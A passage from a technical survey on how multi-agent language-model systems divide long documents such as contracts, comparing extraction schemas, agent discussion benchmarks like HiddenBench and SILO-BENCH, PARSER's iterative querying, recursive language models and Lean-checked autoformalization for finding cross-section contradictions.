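| ReMemR1 | 88.5% | 60.7% |
| PARSER | 87.0% | 87.0% |

PARSER was also faster than MemAgent on the longest documents in a separate test on HotpotQA. With one question at a time, PARSER took 78 seconds per question and MemAgent took 876, although PARSER used two GPUs and MemAgent used one. With 16 questions at once, PARSER took 59 seconds and MemAgent took 102.

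### Choosing facts before knowing what they will meet

A worker has to decide what to extract before it has the facts that the composer will compare it with. This is manageable when the orchestrator has the question and can work out what to request. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* gives the example of finding the second smallest number in a long list. Suppose one worker has 1, 2 and 9, and another has 5, 6 and 7. If each returns its second smallest number, the composer receives 2 and 6 and can't determine that 2 is the answer. If the orchestrator instead requests the two smallest numbers from each worker, the composer receives 1, 2, 5 and 6 and can find the answer. This method works however the list is split.

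The paper expresses the limit that a format imposes as a ratio:

ρ_task = S(h\*(a\*)) / S(y\*)

Here S is the score, y\* is the correct answer, a\* is the best set of returns the format allows, and h\* is the best composer for those returns. The system's score, as a share of the ideal, is this ratio multiplied by one factor for the composer's errors and one for the workers' errors. If the ratio is 0.5 and both factors are 0.9, the system reaches about 40% of the ideal score. Even with perfect workers and a perfect composer, it would reach only 50%. The paper calls this the "silo effect", and fixing it, like fixing the reporting loss from verdicts, requires a better format.

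*SPD-RAG* (Akay, Kartal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an orchestrator can choose the facts in advance. The orchestrator receives the user's question but not the names or contents of the documents, and writes a list of facts to extract. One worker per document searches for each fact and returns either the exact finding or "Not found in this document". A composer then merges the findings. The test had 102 questions about financial reports and academic papers, each with 200,000 to 250,000 tokens of text.

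| Type of question | Number | Extracted facts | One agent with all the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating one fact | 27 | 74.2 | 86.6 |
| Comparison | 15 | 42.2 | 42.7 |
| Clustering | 49 | 57.2 | 67.1 |
| Chain of reasoning | 11 | 44.1 | 60.9 |
| All | 102 | 58.1 | 68.0 |

Extraction cost $0.10 per question, compared with $0.27 for the single agent. It almost matched the single agent on comparison questions, where each worker only has to report the same few figures. It did much worse on questions that need a chain of reasoning, where one fact determines which other facts matter. Part of the gap may be because the workers used a cheaper model and searched their documents instead of reading them in full. Akay and colleagues also found that the orchestrator's list could be too vague for technical papers, so the workers missed relevant facts.

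The forum contradiction would be a comparison question too, if the orchestrator knew to ask about forums. For an open review, where it doesn't, one solution is a fixed schema that asks each worker for every obligation, party, amount, date and exception in its part. Such a list would cover some of the contradictions in Fukui's contract better than others:

| Contradiction | Would the schema capture both sides? |
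|---|---|
| Indemnity cap and uncapped data breaches | Yes, as an amount and an exception |
| Required disclosure and the five-year ban | Yes, as two obligations with a date |
| Singapore arbitration and the Tokyo court | Perhaps, if the workers treat jurisdiction as an obligation |
| Independent sale and required consent | Only the consent, because the right to sell is a permission |

Adding permissions and dispute forums to the schema would fix the last two. But the missing fields are easy to name after reading the contradictions, and another contract might depend on something else, such as a definition. One advantage of a schema is that every worker must fill in the same fields, whether or not a clause looks important. It can also reveal an omission, such as when no worker finds a waiver of consequential damages.

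Free summaries can include facts that the schema's designer didn't foresee. Chain of Agents uses them for tasks without a question, such as summarising a government report, and tells the workers only that the summary should be "relatively long". But each worker decides what to mention from its own part alone, so it has little reason to include an ordinary arbitration clause. A sensible compromise is a schema with an extra field for unusual terms and assumptions, though workers would still leave out a clause that fits no field and looks ordinary.

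More records also mean more work for the composer. If eight workers each return 20 records, the composer has 160 records and 12,720 possible pairs. A program can group the records by subject, but only if the workers label them consistently. If one worker labels its clause "arbitration" and another labels its clause "court jurisdiction", a program that compares only records with the same label will miss the pair.

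A searchable store can bring related records together without exact labels. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), four agents looked for contradictions that researchers had planted in software documentation. One agent recorded at step 2 that an installer's files had shrunk from 960 MB to 400 MB. At step 218, another agent read that they had shrunk to 720 MB, searched the store with that sentence, and got the early record as the first result. It then opened the original passage and reported the contradiction. Three of the four agents included it in their final answers, while a single agent given the task missed it.

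In a second case, an agent summarised one copy of a guide, and another agent later found that summary while working through a slightly different copy. The second agent went back to the first copy and found that the two copies gave different rules for version compatibility. In both cases, the agent checked the original text before reporting the contradiction, which it could do because the stored message led back to the passage. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often the method works.

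## Letting workers question one another

In the designs so far, a worker chooses what to send without knowing what the others have. If workers can talk to each other, one can ask the others what they have. This worked in Chu and Shen's lookup test, where one agent knew which entry it needed from the other. Asking is harder when no worker knows what is missing.

A conversation among the five workers can fail to reveal the contradiction between the forum clauses in three ways:

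- **The fact goes unsent.** The worker on section 2 never mentions arbitration.
- **The fact is ignored.** The worker on section 7 receives the arbitration clause but doesn't compare it with the Tokyo clause.
- **The fact is misused.** The worker compares the two clauses and wrongly concludes that one is an exception to the other.

### Hidden profiles

Psychologists have studied this problem in human groups since 1985, when Stasser and Titus introduced a task known as a *hidden profile*. The facts that everyone in the group shares favour a wrong option. Each member also has private facts, and the right option becomes clear only when the group pools them.

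Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which four agents must choose where to evacuate a village:

| Who has the fact | Fact |
|---|---|
| Everyone | The way to West City is over a bridge, and its hotels have supplies |
| Everyone | The way to East Town is through a tunnel, and it has shelter and volunteers |
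| Everyone | North Hill has a driveway and walking trails, but a mudslide blocks the trails and the school there lacks privacy |
| Agent 1 | The river is just below the bridge |
| Agent 2 | A dam upstream will release water in a minute |
| Agent 3 | A supply truck was heading to the tunnel |
| Agent 4 | A massive fire blocks the supply truck |

The shared facts make North Hill look like the worst choice. But agents 1 and 2 together have the evidence that the bridge is about to flood, and agents 3 and 4 together have the evidence that the tunnel is blocked, which leaves the driveway to North Hill. Like the two forum clauses, the facts in each pair are much more informative together than separately.

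Private facts are less likely to come up in conversation because fewer participants can mention them. Suppose each of four agents has an independent 30% chance of mentioning any fact it has. A fact that all four share then comes up 76% of the time, while a fact that only one has comes up 30% of the time. If each agent has one private fact, all four come up in the same conversation less than 1% of the time.

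In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod published a meta-analysis of 25 years of such studies. According to a summary by Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) in *Consilience*, groups discussed shared facts much more than private ones and were significantly less likely to find the right option than groups whose members all had every fact.

### Facts that nobody sends

Li and his co-authors turned the hidden profile into HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks for language models, presented at ICML 2026. They wrote three of the tasks, adapted five from studies of people, and had GPT-4.1 generate the other 57. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 usually solved it when given all the facts and usually failed when given only one agent's share.

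Across 15 models, agents with divided information chose the right option 30.1% of the time after a discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at pooling information, but it reached 67.1%, compared with 98.1% with all the facts. People had the same difficulty in a smaller test on three of the tasks. With divided information, they were right 12.5% of the time before a group chat and 38.5% afterwards, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts.

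The main cause was that agents didn't share all their facts. On 18 of the tasks, Li and colleagues made each agent disclose every fact it had in the first round. GPT-4.1 then chose correctly 92.6% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 98.2%, so both models could use the facts once they had them. When an extra agent instead summarised what the others had already disclosed, GPT-4.1 reached only 24.1%, because a summary can't include a fact that nobody has mentioned. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.3% with the summaries.

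The size of these improvements is less certain than the final scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 17.3% on the 18 tasks without any intervention, but 55.0% on the full benchmark. Since 15 of the 18 tasks were a random sample, this gap suggests that the two tests differed in more than the tasks they included.

The experiment's rules partly explain why agents left facts out. The prompt limited each message to one or two sentences and didn't tell agents that their information differed. In the evacuation task, each agent had eight facts and couldn't tell which one was private. Telling GPT-4.1 that the agents' information differed raised its score on three tasks from 23.3% to 36.7%, and telling it to share everything raised the score to 46.7%. Both are well below the 73.3% it scored with all the facts, perhaps because eight facts don't fit easily into two sentences.

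Longer discussions didn't reliably help. GPT-4.1's score rose from 10.8% after five rounds to 23.3% after 15, then fell to 13.3% after 20. Larger groups generally gained less from talking. Discussion raised accuracy by 34.8 percentage points in groups of three and 0.6 points in groups of seven, although the groups worked on different tasks.

Facts can also go unsent because a question is too narrow. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested teams on problems from real contracts, merger agreements, company filings, medical records and software. For each problem, they identified a minimal set of facts that together supported the answer. When each participant had one of these facts and a coordinator chose whom to question, the success rate was on average 22.9 percentage points lower than when one model had all the facts.

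On 59 finance problems, Park and colleagues also compared this coordinator with a system in which participants took turns. Taking turns scored 17.8 points higher when each participant had one fact, and 31.4 points higher when one participant had all the facts but one. In the second case, nearly every participant with a needed fact spoke, but the coordinator often asked for only part of what that participant had. When Park and colleagues replaced the coordinator's question with "It is your turn to contribute", the coordinator's disadvantage was no longer significantly larger in the second case than in the first.

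Short messages have a similar effect. On 53 problems about contracts and civil-rights cases, raising the message limit from 32 to 128 tokens increased GPT-5.5's success rate from 55.3% to 78.6%. Raising it to 256 brought no further gain.

### Facts that arrive but don't help

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, reach a different conclusion from HiddenBench. They argue that agents exchange information actively but can't combine it. Their 30 tasks are calculations on data divided among 2 to 100 agents, at three levels of difficulty:

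| Level | Example | Who needs to communicate | DeepSeek-V3.1's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | Find the largest number | Everyone with one collector | 62.0% |
| Neighbours | Compute a running total | Each agent with the next | 35.1% |
| Global shuffle | Sort all the numbers | Potentially everyone with everyone | 11.7% |

The agents could send direct messages, broadcast to the group or use shared files, depending on the test. The 1,620 experiments covered three models and six group sizes. Unlike in HiddenBench, the prompt told agents that none of them had enough information alone. DeepSeek-V3.1 still succeeded only 36.9% of the time overall, GPT-OSS-120B 16.9% and Qwen3-Next 8.2%.

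The agents often organised themselves sensibly. When they had to find the largest number, for example, nearly all of them sent their results to Agent 0 without being told to. Liu and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88.0% for partly correct answers on the aggregation tasks, compared with 62.0% for fully correct ones. They take this as evidence that the agents had nearly all the information and failed to combine it. But an agent can get close to the right average or count with some of the data missing, so agents can also give partly correct answers when others haven't sent them all the facts.

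Their analysis of about 300 runs points in both directions:

- In 112 runs, an agent answered before it had heard from enough of the others. In one case, an agent contacted 28 of the 100 agents and submitted 208 instead of 114.
- In 90 runs, agents submitted different answers.
- In 86 runs, an agent had all the data and still got the answer wrong, such as 619 instead of 620.

A run could have more than one of these problems. The 86 calculation errors are clear cases of misused facts. But the most common problem, answering too early, is closer to the unsent facts in HiddenBench, because the agent never had what it needed.

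A single agent with all the data also succeeded less often as the amount of data grew, so dividing the task isn't the only cause of failure. For GPT-OSS-120B, the single agent's success rate on aggregation tasks fell from 96.7% with two agents' worth of data to 20.0% with a hundred agents' worth. The group did worse than the single agent at every size, but the paper is inconsistent about how much worse. One table implies an average success rate of 61.7% for two agents, while another gives 34.4%.

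*TeamGym* provides a clearer example of facts that are received but not used. In a test on 44 tax-law problems, some participants had the relevant facts and others had none of them. Everyone sent a message at the same time, and a separate model made the final decision. When the participants without relevant facts also received source text, the success rate fell from 69.7% to 22.5%.

Park and colleagues then removed the messages from participants without relevant facts and left the rest unchanged. The success rate rose from 21.2% to 68.9%. The final model had the messages from participants with relevant facts both times, so it must have ignored or misused them when the other messages were present. The experiment doesn't show whether the extra messages were misleading or just too long.

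This is a serious problem for document review, because most sections are irrelevant to any given contradiction. When all five workers discuss the forum clauses, three have neither clause in their sections. Letting workers reply "NO INFORMATION", as in LLM×MapReduce, would keep some of the unnecessary text out of the discussion, but a worker that has overlooked something could also give that reply.

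### Right answers with facts missing

A group of workers can answer a question correctly without having pooled its information. If a user asks for a contract's notice period, the workers may get it right even if none of them has mentioned the arbitration clause. That omission matters only when the next question is about disputes.

*Right Answers, Wrong States* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in tasks about patients and disaster response by scoring a group's answer separately from its reconstruction of the underlying facts. In the main tests, which also included planted false information, the groups answered 64.7% of questions correctly but scored 43.1% for reconstructing the facts.

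A separate test with GPT-4o shows the effect of dividing the information without adding anything false:

| Medical questions | Score | All facts together | Facts divided among agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared facts are enough | Answer | 94.3% | 87.8% |
| Shared facts are enough | Reconstruction | 88.2% | 58.0% |
| Private facts are also needed | Answer | 91.0% | 79.7% |
| Private facts are also needed | Reconstruction | 88.7% | 58.3% |

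Reconstruction scores fell by about 30 percentage points in both sets, while answer scores fell by 6.5 and 11.3 points. Scoring only the answers would therefore miss most of the loss.

Wan and colleagues also tested how well the group's information supported a broader task. They took 100 medical cases in which the group had answered correctly but its reconstruction still contained false information, and asked for a clinical plan based on that reconstruction, covering the diagnosis, alternatives and next steps. In 43 cases, the plan was inconsistent with one based on the correct record. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between two generated plans, but a correct answer to one question was weak evidence that the rest of the record was sound.

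A test of a review system should therefore check both whether the final report is right and which facts reached the composer. If the report misses the forum contradiction, a tester could tell from the messages whether the arbitration clause was never sent or the composer received both clauses and failed to use them.

### Controlling the conversation

The simplest remedy is to structure the discussion. In one version of HiddenBench, each agent spent two rounds offering one or two relevant facts and one reason the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarised the best evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. On the same 18 tasks as the disclosure test, GPT-4.1 reached 80.0%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 72.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 74.3%. GPT-4.1's result was close to its score with forced disclosure, although agents did not have to send everything.

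Telling some agents to disagree was less reliable. One dissenter in a group of four raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. Li and colleagues suggest that dissent can disrupt groups that already coordinate well.

*Consilience* adapts the conversation as it goes along:

1. Each agent gives its current probability for every possible answer.
2. A program measures how uncertain the group is, how much its members disagree, and whether the last message added new evidence. It also watches for repetition, excessive length and early agreement on weak evidence.
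3. A controller chooses the next step. It can challenge the leading answer, ask for an explanation of a disagreement, request a new fact, or bring in an agent that has said little.
4. For a challenge or an explanation, the program picks the agent that disagrees most with the group. For new facts, it picks the agent that has spoken least.
5. The chosen agent sends its message, everyone updates their probabilities, and the process repeats until the agents vote.

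Before each step, the system tries every available action, each in a separate copy of the conversation. If the controller's choice falls too far short of the best one, the system replaces it. Babu and colleagues prove a statistical guarantee about how often the controller's own choice will be good enough, but this is judged by a score for the next step of the discussion, not by whether the group's final answer is right.

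*Consilience*, using a controller based on simple rules, averaged 83% accuracy on HiddenBench across 12 models, compared with 26% when agents just took turns. Single agents with all the facts averaged about 70%. The check on each action seems to add little, since the same models averaged about 82% without it. Removing the action that brings in quiet agents reduced accuracy the most, which again suggests that the main problem was facts that agents hadn't sent.

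Part of the gain may also come from the requests themselves. Asking an agent for a "previously unshared" fact implies that the others have different information, something the original HiddenBench prompt didn't imply. On a second set of tasks, about travel planning, the best controller improved accuracy less, from 49.8% to 66.8%.

These results also suggest that newer models don't overcome the problem by themselves. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, was right 95.4% of the time when it had all the facts but only 43.1% when agents took turns. With the rule-based controller, it solved every task.

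Wan and colleagues' system, ReGround, tries to fix the group's shared record. It looks for agents whose evidence conflicts, asks the others to support or refute each side, and discards facts that reliable sources don't support. Across the models and settings, reconstruction improved by an average of 82.9% in relative terms and answers by 17.6%. But like LLM×MapReduce, ReGround tries to settle conflicts, so in a contract review it could discard one of the two contradictory clauses.

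Training can change who speaks, but this doesn't always produce better answers. Park and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on contract problems as both coordinator and participant. The coordinator learned to question every participant, and its average score rose from 12.0% to 22.4%. It also questioned every participant on merger agreements, but the score there rose only from 5.1% to 5.6%. These results come from a single training run.

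### How document review differs

Some features of these experiments make pooling information harder than in a contract review. The shared facts in a hidden profile favour the wrong option by design, while workers on separate sections may have few shared facts to mislead them. *SILO-BENCH* scores the share of agents that submit the exact answer, but a review succeeds if one agent finds the contradiction and the composer reports it.

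The agents in these benchmarks also know things that a reviewer may not. In HiddenBench they know the options and the decision to make, though not that their information differs. In *SILO-BENCH* they know the question and that others have essential data. A worker asked to review sections 7–8 may not know what question to answer or that others have data it needs, and the workers in Fukui's experiment didn't know that there were other workers.

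Workers may also struggle to find the relevant facts. In HiddenBench, each fact is a short statement in the prompt. Park and colleagues found that dividing the facts among participants lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points, and that giving them source text instead of the facts themselves lowered it by another 19.9. These participants knew what the team had to decide. A reviewer looking for any contradiction has less information to guide the search, so the loss could be larger.

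*Consilience* also needs a fixed list of possible answers so that agents can assign probabilities to them. An open review has no such list. A designer could create one by asking whether each pair of clauses is compatible or contradictory, but each pair would then need its own discussion.

The designer can at least tell workers that others have the remaining sections and that a clause may conflict with one elsewhere. The worker on section 2 could then ask all the others: "Section 2 sends all disputes to arbitration in Singapore. Does your part provide otherwise?" The worker on sections 7–8 can check this against the full text of the Tokyo clause, including any exceptions.

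But the worker on section 2 has no particular reason to ask about arbitration, so it would have to ask about every clause. If each of the eight sections has 20 clauses, the five workers would send 160 questions, each to the other four workers. The worker on sections 7–8 would receive 120 questions about other sections, in addition to its own 40 clauses. Unless the questions leave out a lot of the wording, it would read much of the contract anyway.

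## Letting the orchestrator return to the text

A worker that sees only one part of a contract doesn't know which of its clauses to ask the other workers about. The orchestrator is better placed to know, because it can compare the results from every worker. The fourth condition in the argument that separate reviews miss cross-section defects is that the orchestrator has only those results. A designer can make this condition false by letting the orchestrator send the workers new questions, open passages itself, or run a program on the assembled result.

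A composer that merges structured records in a single pass can't recover a fact that the workers left out. An agent that can reread the text can recover the fact, but only if something prompts the agent to look for it.

### PARSER: new questions in rounds

PARSER, the system by Li and colleagues that stayed accurate on very long documents, is the closest to a contract review with separate workers:

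1. A program cuts the document into chunks of up to 4,096 tokens and assigns a worker to each.
2. The lead agent receives the user's question but no part of the document. It writes one or more queries, and the program sends each query to every worker.
3. Each worker returns an exact quotation from its chunk and a short answer, or just "Unknown". The program discards the unknowns.
4. The lead agent reads what remains, then sends new queries or gives its final answer. It has at most 12 turns.

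Li and colleagues trained only the lead agent and used ordinary small Qwen models as workers. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and its successful behaviour becomes more likely. The lead agent attempted each question five times and was rewarded only when its final answer matched the reference. The 32,768 training questions came from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles. Training raised the 4-billion-parameter version's average accuracy on HotpotQA from 74.4% to 84.6%.

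To separate the effect of asking in rounds from the effect of splitting the document, Li and colleagues also gave the trained lead agent a single worker that had the whole text:

| Version | 56,000 tokens | 896,000 tokens | Average over eight lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One untrained model with the whole document | 74.2% | 34.4% | 64.4% |
| Lead agent and one worker with the whole document | 83.9% | 53.1% | 73.8% |
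| Lead agent and one worker per chunk | 85.7% | 85.4% | 84.6% |

The lead agent helped even when the document wasn't split, although some of that gain comes from its training. Splitting the document added only 2 points at 56,000 tokens but 32 points at 896,000. So for a contract of ordinary length, most of the benefit would probably come from the repeated questions.

The 9-billion-parameter version of PARSER averaged 86.8% on HotpotQA, compared with 80.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the whole document in its context window. But on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which PARSER had not been trained on, their averages were almost the same, at 88.5% and 88.2%. DeepSeek scored higher at every length up to 112,000 tokens, and PARSER scored higher on longer documents.

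PARSER took about four rounds per question, and every worker goes through its chunk in each round. The server can keep the processed chunks in memory, so later rounds process only the new query. If it runs out of memory, the workers must reprocess their chunks, which can take about four times as much input computation as a single pass. PARSER saves computation on output because most workers write only "Unknown". With an input of 896,000 tokens, its agents wrote about 1,300 tokens per question in total, while MemAgent, which reads in sequence, wrote 187,000.

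Two of the published examples show how the lead agent handles conflicting answers from workers. In one, the user asks which French ace pilot and adventurer flew the aircraft *L'Oiseau Blanc*. Some workers name one or both of its two pilots, and another names the painter of a picture with a similar title. The lead agent ignores the painter, sends a query about each pilot and chooses the right pilot.

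In the other example, the user asks who Princess Elene of Georgia's husband was. One worker returns a passage showing that Elene's son was also the son of Prince Archil. Another has a chunk about a Russian grand duchess called Elena, and returns the quotation "Her husband was Prince Nicholas of Greece and Denmark". The lead agent answers "Prince Nicholas", although it has both findings and nine turns left. The quotation is exact, but the lead agent can't open the passage to find out who "her" refers to.

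### An agent that opens passages itself

Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, gave a model two tools. One reads any range of tokens from the document, and the other starts a fresh copy of the model with a task that the parent writes. Each copy has the same two tools. Every agent has a context window of only 8,000 tokens, but it can open any passage, so a single agent could read both forum clauses together.

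Untrained models used these tools badly. GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and the original Qwen model delegated only occasionally, and they sometimes tried to read the whole document in one context or passed the user's question on unchanged. Claude Opus 4.6 divided the document more sensibly but started so many copies that a test of 100 questions cost more than $300, and it still counted too many items.

Sandlund therefore trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters on synthetic demonstrations of three patterns:

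- **When order doesn't matter,** an agent divides its range between copies, which divide it again until each piece is small enough to read. The agents then combine the results on the way back up.
- **When order matters,** each agent reads the next slice, updates a running result and passes the rest of the document to a new copy.
- **At the edge of a slice,** an agent reads a further 200 tokens at a time until it has the whole of the last item.

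One training question is how many sections have more sentences with a proper noun than without one. If a section spans two slices, neither reader has enough text to determine whether it qualifies. Each reader therefore has to return both counts for every section, and the first agent has to include this requirement when it writes the instructions. It could omit a count, just as it could omit a field when choosing the fields of a record.

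On OOLONG-synth, a benchmark in which a model must classify many short entries and then answer questions about the totals, the results were:

| Document length | Sandlund's model, 8,000 tokens per agent | GPT-5.4 with the whole document |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 60.6% | 71.8% |
| 40,000 | 53.5% | 60.0% |
| 80,000 | 56.1% | 53.9% |
| 160,000 | 46.4% | 55.6% |
| 320,000 | 47.0% | 47.9% |

Sandlund concludes that the small model performs as well as GPT-5.4 above 40,000 tokens. The small model was 9 points behind at 160,000 tokens, but with only 30 questions at each length, that difference could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 is no longer a leading model.

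On a second benchmark, RULER, the model found planted facts every time, even in documents of 320,000 tokens. But its score for identifying the most common words fell from 100% at 10,000 tokens to 18% at 320,000, because it lost information when combining word counts. Its score for following a chain of variables fell from 100% to 64%. The training documents were no longer than about 14,000 tokens. Sandlund did not measure the computation used, but argues that it grows only in proportion to the document's length.

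In a contract review, an agent might receive two results that seem to conflict and need to reread the passages behind them. The tools allow this, but the model doesn't learn to do it from any of the three patterns. It learned to divide a document and combine the results, so it may not reopen the passages.

### Recursive Language Models and the test on pairs

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) has the model write a program to read the document. The system stores the whole document as a variable in a Python session. The root model, which acts as the orchestrator, gets only basic information such as the document's length and first few words. It writes code to search the text, cut it up and send pieces to other models. The root model sees shortened printouts of the results, and the session keeps the full results in variables. The final answer can be a variable too,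 so it can be longer than the root model could write out.

In the main tests, GPT-5 was the root model and GPT-5-mini read the pieces. Both relied on a prompt that explained the session and gave examples of useful code, without special training. At a "recursion depth" of 1, the code calls ordinary models, while at greater depths the models it calls get their own sessions and can call others.

The test most relevant to cross-section defects is OOLONG-Pairs, which has 20 tasks on 32,000 tokens of text. The text is a list of general-knowledge questions, each with a date and a user number. One task is to list all pairs of users who each asked at least one question whose answer is a number or a place. Missing pairs and wrong pairs both lower the F1 score.

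| System | F1 score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0.1 | $0.16 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.1, text in a file | 6.5 | $2.99 |
| GPT-5 with code and calls to other models, text in its context | 28.4 | $1.11 |
| Recursive model without calls to other models | 43.9 | $0.69 |
| Recursive model, depth 1 | 58.0 | $0.33 |
| Recursive model, depth 3 | 76.0 | $0.39 |

GPT-5 alone scored almost nothing, although the text easily fits in its context window. The length of the answer may be part of the problem. In one run that Zhang and colleagues describe, 131 users met the condition, so the answer had to list 8,515 pairs.

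In the run that Zhang and colleagues describe, no model compared two entries, although they say that each task requires work on nearly all pairs of entries. The program sent 787 entries to a model in batches of 100 for labelling, and a short loop then paired the qualifying users. Whether a pair qualifies depends only on the labels of each user's own questions, and the task lists those labels in advance. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), a later paper that uses the same test, includes these steps in the prompt for one of its systems: classify the records, compute the pairs and write the list.

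The test therefore shows that a model can plan a large job and combine the results in code, which is closer to merging extracted facts than to finding contradictions. A label on the arbitration clause alone could not reveal its conflict with the Tokyo clause unless someone already knew to label each clause by forum.

However, the same system could compare clauses directly. The root model could write a loop that sends every pair of sections to another model to check for conflicts. For the eight-section contract, this takes 28 calls and reads each section seven times. If the contract has 70,000 tokens, the calls read 490,000 in total. This is the planned pairing of sections again, except that the orchestrator writes the plan itself. The published tests don't show whether a model would write such a loop when the user asks only for a contract's faults.

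The run with 131 users also failed. Its root model, Qwen3-Coder, built a complete answer in its first step, then repeated the work five times. It finally ignored the stored answers and wrote a new one, which was wrong. The run cost $1.12. Qwen3-Coder scored only 23.1 on OOLONG-Pairs at depth 1, and greater depth didn't help because it often made programming errors, as did the models it called.

Costs also vary a lot between runs. On the original OOLONG test, the average cost at depth 2 was $1.10 per task, with a standard deviation of $3.25. The recursive model may not be worthwhile for short texts, since it consistently beat GPT-5 only above about 16,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues think training could make such systems more reliable. When they trained a small Qwen model on about 1,000 recorded runs of a larger one, its scores improved by a median of 28%.

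### A defect that the loop finds

Suppose a lead agent starts its review of the contract by asking the five workers for the main terms in their parts.

1. The worker on sections 1–2 returns "disputes go to arbitration in Singapore". The worker on sections 7–8 returns "the Tokyo District Court hears disputes about termination".
2. The lead agent suspects a conflict, but section 2 might cover only some disputes. It opens both sections and finds "all disputes" in one and "exclusive jurisdiction" in the other.
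3. It asks every worker whether any clause makes an exception to either rule or ranks one above the other. All five return "Unknown".
4. It reports the contradiction and quotes both clauses.

PARSER's lead agent can't open passages, so in step 2 it would instead ask for the exact wording of each clause. Step 3 helps prevent the system from falsely reporting a conflict, although a worker can still overlook a clause that reconciles the two.

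If the sections are equally long, the agents read the whole contract twice and a quarter of it once more, for a total of 2.25 times its length. Six workers covering every pair would read three times its length. But the agents have looked closely at only one pair, which they chose because the first round happened to mention both forums.

### A defect that raises no suspicion

The definition of "Business Day" in section 1 uses a calendar that doesn't suit the deadline in section 5. The worker on sections 1–2 returns "section 1 defines the usual terms, including Business Day". The worker on section 5 returns "the customer must file within two Business Days". Both returns are correct, and nothing in them suggests a conflict. The lead agent could find the problem by opening sections 1 and 5, but it has no reason to choose that pair over the other 27.

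The chance that such a system finds a defect is the product of three probabilities:

P(found) = P(suspicion) × P(opens both passages | suspicion) × P(recognises the conflict | both open)

If the first round raises a suspicion 30% of the time and each of the later steps succeeds 95% of the time, the system finds about 27% of the defects. Even if the later steps always succeeded, it would find only 30%. A better model could raise suspicions more often in the first round, but only if the sub-agents' returns contain some clue.

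It is also unclear when the lead agent should stop. If the user asks when a film's director was born, the lead agent can stop once it has the date, but an open review has no such end point. PARSER prompts the lead agent to rephrase its query when the workers return nothing. Rephrasing doesn't help if the question is whether any clause contradicts another, since every worker may correctly return "Unknown", as in LLM×MapReduce.

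The designer can instead make some lookups compulsory. A program could collect every defined term from section 1 and ask every worker to quote each passage that uses it. With 30 terms and five workers, this takes 150 short answers. The lead agent would then have the definition of "Business Day" next to the deadlines that depend on it. This wouldn't find the forum contradiction, which involves no defined term, so the program would also need other compulsory questions or the loop over all pairs.

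### Testing the assembled whole with a program

When a computer can check the sub-agents' work, it can find errors that the orchestrator doesn't suspect. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026) used an orchestrator and sub-agents to translate a theorem from quantum physics into Lean, a formal language with a program that checks every logical step of a proof. The orchestrator assigned tasks to the sub-agents and combined their results. The project's core has 233 files and about 62,000 lines of code. The researchers recorded model costs of $20,206 for the whole library and estimate that the theorem itself accounts for $5,548.

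Lean checks each file against the files it imports, so a full build, which compiles all the files together, tests many relations between the workers' contributions:

- If a proof cites a result that doesn't exist in another file, the build fails.
- If one worker proves a result only for chains with at least one particle and another applies it to an empty chain, the build fails.
- If a worker changes a shared definition, any proof that no longer works with the new version stops the build.

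Building ordinary software catches fewer such faults. For example, if two functions share a time value but one uses seconds and the other uses milliseconds, the program may still compile because both treat the value as a plain number. A test that runs the functions together can reveal the mistake, but someone has to write it.

Lu and colleagues note that even Lean "checks the proof but not the choice of statement". In the first round, the agents assumed they could normalise the tensors in two ways at once, which is impossible for most tensors. As a result, they correctly proved a much narrower theorem, and many later proofs relied on the same assumption. Human supervisors caught such errors by reviewing a 150-page "blueprint", a readable version of the mathematics with links to the code.

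The blueprint also had cross-section defects. After repeated edits, some of its text no longer matched the Lean code. A program could confirm that every link led to an existing piece of code, but not that the text and the code stated the same theorem. Lu and colleagues used both an automated reviewer and human review to check that.

Contracts allow similar checks on links. A program can confirm that section 11 exists when section 3 refers to it, or that every capitalised term has a definition. But a contract in ordinary prose has no build that fails when two rules conflict. To get one, someone first has to write the rules in a formal language. For the forum clauses, they might be:

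1. For every dispute d, forum(d) = Singapore.
2. For every dispute d about termination, forum(d) = Tokyo.
3. Singapore ≠ Tokyo.
4. At least one dispute about termination occurs.

A program can derive a contradiction from these four lines, but the result depends on how the translator read the contract. The contradiction disappears without line 4, because the rules are consistent as long as nobody has a dispute about termination. It also disappears if the translator treats the second rule as an exception to the first. If one worker translates section 2 as "arbitrated in Singapore" and another translates section 7 as "heard by a court in Tokyo", the program finds no contradiction unless another rule states that both can't apply to the same dispute. The workers therefore need a shared vocabulary before they start. The blueprint provided one for Lu and colleagues by putting results from several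 papers into one notation.

The user also has to ask Lean explicitly to check whether a contract's rules contradict each other. Otherwise Lean accepts a proof even when the theorem's assumptions are contradictory, because any conclusion follows from such assumptions. Lu and colleagues name contradictory assumptions as one way a formalisation can go wrong.

Even that would not be enough for the delivery conflict. Let a be the day on which the customer approves the design and t the day of delivery. The three clauses require t ≤ 60, t ≥ a and a ≤ 90. They are consistent, since the customer could approve on day 30 and the supplier could deliver on day 45. The fault appears only if the user asks whether the supplier can comply whatever day the customer chooses. If the customer approves on day 75, the supplier can't comply because the delivery deadline has already passed.

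## Giving one reader the whole document

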